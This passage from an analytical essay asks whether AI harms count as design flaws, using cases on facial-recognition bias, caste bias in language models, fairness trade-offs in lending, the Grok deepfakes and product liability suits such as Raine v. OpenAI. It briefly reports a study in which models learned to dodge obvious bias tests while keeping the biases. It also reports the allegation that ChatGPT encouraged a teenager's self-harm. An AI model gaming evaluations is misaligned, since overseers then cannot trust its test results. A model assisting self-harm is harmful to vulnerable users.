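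Police already had a more accurate version of the system. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained it produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased version. The data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only about a week before commenting publicly, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The heuristic correctly classifies this bias as something a new version could reduce, but the forces valued the extra leads, so they didn't use the better version.

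The Home Office has since bought another algorithm and says independent testing found no statistically significant bias in it. The department planned further tests for early 2026. The result is encouraging, but bias can be statistically insignificant either because it is tiny or because the test was too small to detect it.

The same version of a system can be biased or not, depending on how people set it up. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) also evaluated face recognition for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, including live systems that scan passers-by. These systems report a match when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. MCTD, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, notes that the Metropolitan Police's live system showed no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. According to Biometric Update's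 *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56, and a significant imbalance between groups appeared.

An operator can therefore reduce the bias by changing one number, and can bring it back just as easily. Someone whom the police stop by mistake has little reason to care whether the new setting counts as "a new version of the AI". The distinction is important for deciding who is responsible, though, because the developer may have supplied software that is fair at a setting of 0.6 to a police force that runs it at 0.56.

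### The wrong target

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is an algorithm that many American hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated that cost as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

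The algorithm predicted cost reasonably accurately for both groups, so adding more Black patients to the data would have changed little. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

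This result supports the heuristic, because a new version reduced the harm. It also shows why laypeople might look for the wrong remedy. The bias was visible only to someone who could compare the scores with a separate measure of how ill the patients were. Choosing a better target also required deciding what the programme was for, and more data could not settle that.

### Caste in language models

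Language models learn from enormous collections of text that contain people's prejudices. They also do many different tasks, so a bias can disappear from one task and survive in another. Aggarwal and colleagues cite *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2025) as direct evidence that large language models reproduce stereotypes about caste in social, economic, educational and political matters.

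Newer models have improved on some biases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes treatment gaps and race-based misconceptions in earlier models, but finds no measurable racial or sex disparity when several recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, assess pain. It limits this finding to pain assessment because the same model families still show bias when they fill in blanks or help with recruitment.

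In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested how much models' answers depend on how a question identifies people. They gave models short stories about two people and asked questions that the stories didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". Some stories named the groups directly, as in "the Muslim and the Christian". Others only hinted at them, for example by saying that Person A prays namaz, the Muslim daily prayer, or wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. Volunteers had confirmed that each hint suggested the intended group.

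Eight open-weight models answered correctly 87% of the time on average when the stories named the groups, but 27% of the time when the stories only hinted at them. Average bias rose from 0.05 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Replacing the hints with neutral details, such as a blue pen, raised accuracy to at least 93%, so the format of the stories didn't cause the drop. Vedula and colleagues also tested three closed models on a smaller sample. These were much less biased but answered "unknown" less often than they should have.

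Caste was the worst category, with an average score of 0.60 among the open-weight models. Vedula and colleagues then added instructions to be fair and five worked examples, which cut average bias across all categories by 79%. The score for caste fell to 0.23, still more than four times that of any other category. Even this improvement may overstate the method's effect, because the worked examples came from the test's own dataset and the models may partly have learned that "unknown" was usually the right answer.

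Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, suggest that safety training often teaches models to avoid obvious bias tests without changing the underlying associations. In their fill-in-the-blank tests, models declined to link a caste with negative words 8.7% of the time, but with positive words such as "pure" only 1% of the time. The study calls for some caution because its researchers work for the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, and because their summary that models resist stereotypes on explicit questions fits poorly with one of their results. When models agreed to choose between two groups for a position of authority, they picked the stereotypical option 98% of the time.

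### Repairs at different depths

The easiest repair is a better prompt, but it is unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found that biases in a base model carried over strongly when people adapted it with prompts, and that no prompting strategy consistently reduced them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined how often different castes appeared in stories by GPT-4 Turbo. In stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the share of the General category, which covers the historically more privileged castes, was 57 percentage points above its share of the population. Asking for "another" story helped in some states but overcompensated in others, where some disadvantaged groups appeared too often and others too rarely.

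Changes inside the model look more promising. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) adjusted the weights of base models to weaken stereotypes. The same adjustments worked in versions further trained to follow instructions, with only a minor loss of language ability. If that holds widely, a developer could repair one base model and reduce bias in many products. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) instead changes how a model selects words as it writes. It reports less caste bias in several models, but describes bias as particularly persistent in Indian contexts where the training data deeply encode social hierarchies.

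These repairs can have side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often affected others. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) warns that removing bias from data can make a model worse at its task. A developer that tests only for the bias it meant to fix could easily release a version that is fairer to women but less fair to religious minorities.

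### Whether a repair lasts

A new version can also bring back biases that an earlier one had reduced, as Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) found in *When LLMs Imagine People*. They asked 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and several by the French company Mistral, to invent 10,000 people each, then measured how closely traits such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation or social class. Newer and larger models weren't consistently fairer.

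Changing a model after testing can also introduce bias. To run a model more cheaply, companies often compress it by storing its weights less precisely. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) compressed three models to various degrees and gave them 12,148 questions about social groups. At the most extreme compression, 6% to 21% of the questions that had previously received unbiased answers received stereotyped ones. This change tended not to show in average scores, so a bank that compressed a well-tested model might never notice it.

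In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tracked one preference in language models over a year. The models acted as investors and read pitches from imaginary founders. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. In all 16 rounds of testing, founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money than those from less prestigious ones. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, since it might reflect a real commercial advantage. The preference persisted when new models replaced older ones, though its strength changed, which suggests that it is a general trait of language models rather than a fault in one release.

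Only one of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025 was available under the same name a year later. With identical prompts, its preference for elite founders was about four fifths as large as before. The 2025 test didn't record which model had actually answered, so the cause is uncertain. Still, an investment fund relying on the first audit would have had the wrong figure without changing anything itself. Likewise, a developer who tests a fix can show only that it worked for one model at one time.

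### What no retraining can equalise

Enough effort might reduce all the biases described so far. But when groups have different base rates, there is a mathematical limit on how far one model can treat them alike.

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whom its model expects to default. Four quantities describe how well this works for a group:

- p is the base rate, the share of applicants who would default.
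- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who really would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender wrongly approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender wrongly refuses.

Three of these determine the fourth. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the lender correctly refuses (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong refusals by the (1 − p)N reliable borrowers gives an equation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

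FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that half of the applicants in one group would default, and a fifth of those in another. Suppose also that the lender has made its model so that, in both groups, 80% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted (PPV = 0.8) and it approves 20% of those who would default (FNR = 0.2).

| | Group with 50% defaults | Group with 20% defaults |
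|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be refused as one in the second, even though refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups. The ratio stays at four as long as PPV and FNR match across the groups, because it then depends only on the default rates. The lender could equalise the false positive rates, but then refusals would be correct more often for one group, or the model would miss a larger share of defaulters in one group. Retraining cannot equalise all three measures while the default rates differ, unless the model makes no wrong refusals.

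A better model can still help. If 95% of refusals were correct and the lender missed only 5% of defaulters, the false positive rates would fall to 5% in the first group and 1.25% in the second. The first group's rate would still be four times the second's, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75, and 75 fewer reliable borrowers in the first group would be refused loans.

The lender could also put more effort into the group that suffers more errors. Suppose a loan officer rereads the first group's refusals and reverses three quarters of the wrong ones without approving any defaulters. The lender then refuses 25 reliable borrowers in that group instead of 100, and the false positive rate is 5% in both groups. The accuracy of refusals now differs, with about 94% correct in the first group and 80% in the second, but few people would object to that as strongly as to the original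 gap. It is mathematically impossible to equalize every measure at once, but the lender can still equalize the one that matters most to borrowers.

Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge such a limit in their introduction, where they say it is mathematically impossible to achieve "parity of outcomes" across groups unless the data meet conditions that are often unattainable. That is too strong if taken literally, because a lender can get equal approval rates by approving the same share of each group. The difficulty is in satisfying several reasonable standards of fairness at once. But the admission is important for their definition, because it means their standard example of a safety risk includes cases that no version can completely fix.

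### If nobody can remove the hazard

Not knowing how to fix a flaw is different from having a proof that no fix exists. Researchers may yet find a way to weaken caste stereotypes, but no model can avoid the limit set by the equation. If a flaw counted as a safety risk only when it could be eliminated, the unequal refusals in the example would stop counting as one once someone proved they were unavoidable. Lenders would then have a reason to prove that their models' bias could not be removed.

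Requiring only mitigation avoids this problem. The better model and the loan officer both reduce the number of reliable borrowers who lose out, so the risk still counts as an AI safety risk even though part of it remains. Article 9(3) of the EU's AI Act similarly refers to risks that can be reasonably "mitigated or eliminated". The same test would also count unemployment as an AI safety risk.

The design-flaw definition has a deeper problem, because it is hard to say where the flaw is if the sample is representative, the target is right and the records are accurate. The lender has chosen which measure of fairness to satisfy, and another lender could reasonably choose differently. Guide 51's term "residual risk" fits what remains better than "flaw" does. Under a harm-based definition, the unequal refusals count as a safety risk whether or not the design is flawed.

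Withdrawing the model would stop it from refusing anyone, but counting withdrawal as a new version would make the heuristic meaningless, as would counting a chatbot that refuses every request. Withdrawal also may not reduce harm, because applicants would go back to moneylenders or to the loan officers whose prejudices the model may have learned. It makes more sense to treat withdrawal as one way of managing a risk, and to compare it with the alternatives, than as proof that the design was at fault.

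The most effective fix may be to change the loan rather than the model. Suppose farmers in the first group default often because the lender requires equal monthly payments, while they earn most of their money at harvest. A loan with payments due after the harvest could lower their default rate. If the rate fell from 50% to 20%, the two groups would have the same base rate and the mathematical conflict would disappear.

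### Evidence that would settle a case

Whether a particular bias can be fixed is mostly something developers have to test, and each source of bias needs a different test. If the sample underrepresents a group, developers can add records from that group in stages and retrain each time. If the group's error rate keeps falling, the sample was at least part of the problem. If the rate levels off while it is still high, more of the same data probably won't help.

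Checking the target requires an independent measure of what the system is supposed to achieve, as Obermeyer and colleagues had for illness. Past discrimination is harder to detect from a lender's own records because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One solution is to lend to a small random selection of people whom the model would refuse and see how many repay. The lender would lose some money, but it would learn how many of its refusals are mistaken and get a much better estimate of each group's default rate.

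With those default rates, the equation shows that a fourfold difference in wrongful refusals is the smallest the lender can achieve without giving up equality on another measure. If the model refused reliable borrowers in the first group eight times as often as those in the second, something else would be wrong with it, and the developer could look for the cause.

A convincing test of a repair also has to rule out other explanations. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* recommends comparing the original model with two retrained ones, one trained on the original data and one on the corrected data. Otherwise a developer might credit the correction with an improvement that any retraining would have produced. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends using several names for each group and reporting both how much a model's answers vary by chance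 and the smallest difference the test could have detected. Without that last figure, a reader who sees that a test found no bias can't tell whether there was none or the test was too weak to detect it.

The tests should include questions that don't look like bias tests, and they should use the version that customers will run, after any compression. Using the same test for successive systems makes the results comparable. For example, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* reports that the NPL evaluated Corsight's live face-recognition system with the method and images it had used for an earlier system. Because providers replace models on their own schedule, Facchini argues that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should come with a record of which version produced it.

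## Is misuse a failure of design?

If better data makes a credit model fairer, the model's old design was clearly part of the problem. A malicious deepfake is harder to blame on design because somebody chose to make it. Aggarwal and colleagues still attribute it to missing safeguards in the image generator. The opposing view is that the generator is only a tool and the harm comes from the person who used it.

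### Causing, enabling and failing to prevent

In case B, a user makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate. He causes the harm by choosing the photograph and requesting the deepfake. The developer enables it by supplying a generator that makes such images in seconds, without the skill they used to require. If the developer could have blocked the request and didn't, it also failed to prevent the harm.

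A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a particular contribution. This generator wouldn't have made the picture if the user hadn't asked for it, or if a good filter had been in place. By this test, both the user and the missing filter are causes, but the test can't establish which is the "root" cause. The shop that sold the user his phone also counts as a cause, though hardly anyone would blame it. To decide who is responsible, people also need a view about what each party could have known and ought to have done.

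Enabling a harm is different from failing to prevent it. A shop that sells a kitchen knife to a future attacker enables a stabbing, but has no further part in it. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer doesn't enable the drowning, but it is his job to prevent it. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers resembles both, because it supplies the tool and handles every request. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it is more like the knife shop, though it still chose what to publish.

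The generator also does much more of the work than a knife does, since it draws the body from a sentence the user types. An artist who drew the same picture to order would share the blame. A generator can't, so the artist's share must fall on the people who built or ran it, or on nobody.

### What a model can't see

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against expecting a model to prevent its own misuse. They argue that whether an output is safe usually depends on the context, which the model often can't see.

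Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The email might mention only an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The criminal doesn't have to show the model the malicious web page or attachment, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They make a similar argument about disinformation. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote anything false to summarise true news stories, then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

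Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can catch a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think it is easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account and perhaps the attack itself.

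They made an exception for sexual images of people who hadn't consented, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A model has no information about whether the person in a picture has consented, so the only sure way to refuse such images is to refuse all intimate images. They consider this trade-off worthwhile, unlike that of banning emails, and many developers accept it. They still want models to refuse outputs they consider harmful in any context, including images of child sexual abuse.

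So their argument supports only the claim that a missing safeguard is a poor explanation of misuse when no safeguard could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. That condition holds for many phishing emails, but much less so for a request to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. The argument therefore doesn't support a general claim that deepfakes are purely the user's fault.

### What a provider can foresee

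The best argument for treating misuse as a design failure is that the provider has much more information and control than the model does. A provider chooses the default settings, decides which requests to filter and who gets access, and receives reports of abuse. It can predict that some users of a photo-editing tool will try to make nude images of people they know, even though it can't know what a particular user intends. A single change to the tool affects every user, whereas the police have to find offenders one at a time, usually after the harm.

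The provider can also ask for missing context. A company that wanted to offer intimate images of real people could require evidence of their consent, which would partly make up for the model's lack of this information.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes judgement, and a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This differs only modestly from Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they also allow exceptions.

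Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further than either. He works in system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how hazards arise across systems of machines, people and organisations. He takes the system to include the model, the software that runs it, the interface, the operators and users, and the aims of the organisation in charge. In his view, safety has to be designed into all of these, not just the model.

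Dobbe's view resolves much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often can't prevent misuse, but Aggarwal and colleagues can also be right that the design was deficient, if "design" includes the interface, the access rules and the monitoring. But counting users as part of the system makes the design-flaw definition even harder to limit, so the definition needs a standard for which safeguards a provider should have supplied.

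### The Grok images

The dispute became public in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or see-through clothes, and some of the pictures showed children. Grok often posted the results publicly underneath the original photograph, so the same service made and distributed the pictures.

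X first focused on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. It then limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but still let subscribers make the pictures. After further criticism, X said it would block the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. British and EU regulators opened investigations into the platform itself.

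The last of these changes is the most informative. Under the remediability heuristic, the risk was a safety risk because a new version could conceivably mitigate it. But there are stronger grounds for blaming the design. The company could recognise the type of request without knowing the user's motives, and the restriction left Grok's other uses intact. People had also been making sexual deepfakes for years, so the abuse was easy to foresee. None of this excuses the users, who knew whose photographs they were altering.

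The EU has since amended its AI Act to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Prosecutors could already pursue users under laws against sharing such images, and the ban lets regulators act against the systems.

### Defects in product liability law

Courts have long decided when a manufacturer should pay for harm that a user helped to cause. An influential guide in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack. It has a design defect, like a bottle designed with glass that is too thin, if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm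 and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

ASTRA's definition resembles the first kind of defect and its heuristic resembles the second. The definition requires a deviation from the intended function, but a court can find a design defect without one. For example, it can accept that an image generator works as its makers intended and still decide that they should have built it differently.

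A claimant who relies on the *Restatement* usually has to show what the better design would have been. The court then considers how much safer that design would be, what it would cost, and whether it would make the product less useful. Some states use other tests. California's Supreme Court set out two in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a claimant can use either. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

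Misuse doesn't automatically protect a manufacturer under any of these tests. Carmakers, for example, have to consider what happens to the people inside a car when it crashes, because crashes are foreseeable even though they aren't an intended use. Misuse is a stronger defence when it was too unusual for the manufacturer to reasonably foresee. An injured user's own carelessness can also reduce the compensation.

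Claimants find it harder to win when someone else deliberately uses a product to commit a crime, because a court may decide that the crime broke the causal link between the design and the injury. OpenAI relies on a similar argument in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

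The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children.

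Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability for damage caused by a defective product isn't reduced just because a third party's action also contributed, although it can be reduced or removed if the injured person was at fault. So if a court found the generator in case B defective, the developer couldn't reduce what it owed the classmate by blaming the user. But she would need to have suffered damage that the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm. A violation of her privacy wouldn't be enough by itself.

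### Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* tests these ideas in a case where the user was also the person harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

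The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They say this was the predictable result of OpenAI's decisions. ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, in May 2024, shortly before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

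These allegations matter for design because they identify alternatives, such as the old refusal rule and the firm refusals that, the Raines say, ChatGPT still gave to requests that infringed copyright. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, the company had information about the danger that the model alone might have lacked, which weakens any defence based on missing context.

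The Raines claim that GPT-4o is defective under both of California's tests. They argue that ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to befriend a child and then help him harm himself, and that the risks of the design far outweighed its benefits.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the full chat history shows that ChatGPT didn't cause the death. It says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context.

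In a filing quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company points out that its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

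Some items on OpenAI's list are stronger defences than others. An unauthorised use can still be foreseeable, and OpenAI's terms of service and its instructions to the model about self-harm suggest that it foresaw users asking about the subject. A rule that users must accept may help the company argue that Adam shared responsibility, but it doesn't show that the design was reasonable.

The argument about causation is stronger. If Adam was already in serious danger, the Raines have to persuade a court that the design was still a substantial factor in his death. The 100 referrals could support either side, because they suggest that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation.

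### What the courts have decided so far

The main ruling since then has been procedural. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups *Raine* with other cases against OpenAI so that one court can manage similar claims. It doesn't determine whether ChatGPT is defective. Twelve cases are now proceeding together in San Francisco. Five of the eight described in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In January 2026, an article on the legal website Mondaq noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether there was a defect, or what caused the death.

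One obstacle is that product liability traditionally covers products and not services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a software-based service. It adds that the judge in an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated another company's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The Mondaq article, however, says the question was still open when that case settled. Either way, allowing a claim to proceed is much weaker than finding that the chatbot was defective.

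Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that American courts increasingly look at particular features instead of asking whether software in general is a product. In one such case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

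The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. A lawyer can separate Instagram's endless scrolling from the posts, which other people wrote. In *Raine*, much of the alleged harm came from sentences that ChatGPT wrote, so its design is harder to separate from its content. That could help the Raines, because OpenAI can't attribute the sentences to another user, but it could also help OpenAI if a court decides that the claim is about speech that the American constitution protects rather than about design.

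Public authorities have begun to make similar claims. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. As the title suggests, these cases rely on consumer law, so they may show whether a state can challenge a design without first establishing what counts as a product.

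### Reasonable and conceivable alternatives

The *Restatement* and the remediability heuristic both compare an existing system with a better one, but the *Restatement* requires the better one to be "reasonable", which is much stricter than the heuristic's "conceivable". An invented example shows the difference. Each week, an image generator receives 1,000 requests for sexual pictures of real people who haven't consented, along with many millions of harmless requests.

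| Version | Abusive pictures prevented | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses to undress people in uploaded photographs | 900 | 2,000 |
| Refuses to draw people at all | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |

Both alternatives satisfy the heuristic because each mitigates the risk. The first refuses about two harmless requests for every abusive picture it prevents, and a court could easily find it reasonable. The second prevents another 100 abusive pictures but refuses another 4,998,000 harmless requests, nearly 50,000 for each additional picture prevented. A court would be much less likely to require the second, although the figures can't determine how many refusals are justified to prevent one victim's suffering.

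The first alternative also lets 100 abusive pictures through. No safeguard stops every determined user, so a picture that gets past a good one isn't proof that the design was defective. Under the heuristic, it would still count as a safety risk as long as someone could imagine a better filter. This overinclusion is less of a problem in a research database, where it mostly wastes time, than in court, where it could cost a company millions.

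Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one, including an update, exists or later becomes available. Thubron reports that OpenAI made several changes to ChatGPT as a result of the lawsuit, including a rule against discussing suicide with users under 18. Under the heuristic, the new rule would be enough to classify the earlier danger as a safety risk. To establish a defect, a claimant would also have to show that the earlier version was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

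The old refusal rule is good evidence for the Raines that an alternative design was feasible, because OpenAI had already used it. Whether it was the better design is more debatable, since OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal might make a distressed person feel rejected and leave them with nobody to talk to. There are also options besides refusing and continuing the conversation. The complaint cites an open letter from September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it isn't human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line. The court will have to consider which designs were available when Adam was using the product, and whether they would have made a difference.

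Hindsight can make this comparison unfair to developers. Chambers describes how claimants in product trials use internal emails and side-by-side comparisons to show what a company released and could have released. After a death, jurors may find the safer option obvious even if it was one of hundreds of proposals at the time. Requiring a claimant to name the alternative and defend its costs gives developers some protection against hindsight that the word "conceivably" doesn't.

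Under the stricter test, some misuse is also not a design failure. If a criminal asks for an ordinary email and adds the malicious link himself, no reasonable version of the model may have been able to stop him. Banks, email companies and their customers then have to pay for other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these costs because they profit from the beneficial uses, but wrote in 2024 that no legal tool existed to make them do so. A design-defect claim wouldn't make them pay either, since it depends on showing that the developer should have built something else.

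## Harm from systems that work as intended

The design-flaw definition of AI risk compares a system with what somebody meant to build, whereas a court in a design-defect case asks what the developer should have built. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to decide whose intention counts. For a credit model, it might be the engineers' intention, the bank's or the regulator's. The borrowers usually have no say, and neither do the people who live near a weapon's target.

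### Meeting a specification

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that developers' intentions cannot define safety. In engineering, a system requirement describes what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' intent or needs, while safety concerns whether the system harms its surroundings. She criticizes AI researchers for conflating the two by treating safety as alignment with human values. Values are subjective statements of what people want, so in her view alignment is a kind of system requirement. A developer who confuses alignment with safety may stop work once the system does what its makers wanted.

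In her example of the self-driving car, the system requirement is to get into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that this must not make any road user travelling at a legal speed brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second and pulls in ahead of a driver travelling at 25. She must slow by 5 metres per second before she closes the gap. Ignoring her reaction time, the braking she needs is the square of that difference divided by twice the gap. With a gap of 10 metres, it is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25 metres per second squared. With a gap of 5 metres, it is 2.5. The self-driving car reaches the right lane in both cases and so meets the system requirement, but it meets the safety requirement only if the gap is at least 6.25 metres.

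Supporters of the design-flaw definition could reply that the developer should put both requirements into the specification. Cutting in too sharply would then deviate from the car's intended function. This works for any harm that somebody anticipates. But to write the second requirement, the engineers had to ask who could get hurt, which is a different question from what the car is for. They needed an idea of harm before they could define a flaw.

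The second requirement also has a gap, since it doesn't protect a speeding driver, although a crash would injure her just as badly. Khlaaf argues more generally that even well-intentioned specifications need risk assessments and extra oversight, because complex systems used on a large scale will cause harms that their designers didn't explore.

She also denies that alignment is a subset of safety, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. A car that ignored its instructions would also endanger the driver behind it, so making the car follow instructions is part of protecting that driver.

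### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the accident framework of Amodei and colleagues against real cases. For each of three categories in the framework, they found a case that seemed to fit and compared the technical failure with what investigators had blamed.

Raji and Dobbe use two car crashes to illustrate "safe exploration", which means avoiding harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators, but according to Raji and Dobbe, the National Transportation Safety Board found that "they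 rarely did so". The board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write instead that the car detected the woman early enough to stop, but engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. This account is compatible with the journalists' if the software detected an object without recognising it as a pedestrian. But a company that acted only on the journalists' explanation would improve the car's vision and might leave the brake off.

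The switched-off brake is hard to classify under the design-flaw definition. The safeguards were defective before the car left the garage, and a new version could have turned the brake back on. But the engineers intended the brake to be off, so the car didn't deviate from their intentions. The switched-off brake counts as a flaw only if we judge it by what someone else intended, such as a regulator or the people who used the road.

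In May 2016, a Tesla running its Autopilot software crashed near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver, who died, could have overridden the system but didn't react. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed overreliance on automation among the key causes.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, not how the feature worked. This is too simple for the Tesla crash, which also involved a design flaw. They quote the NTSB's finding that Autopilot's way of monitoring the driver's use of the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". People searching for design flaws would find this one if they examined more than the vision software.

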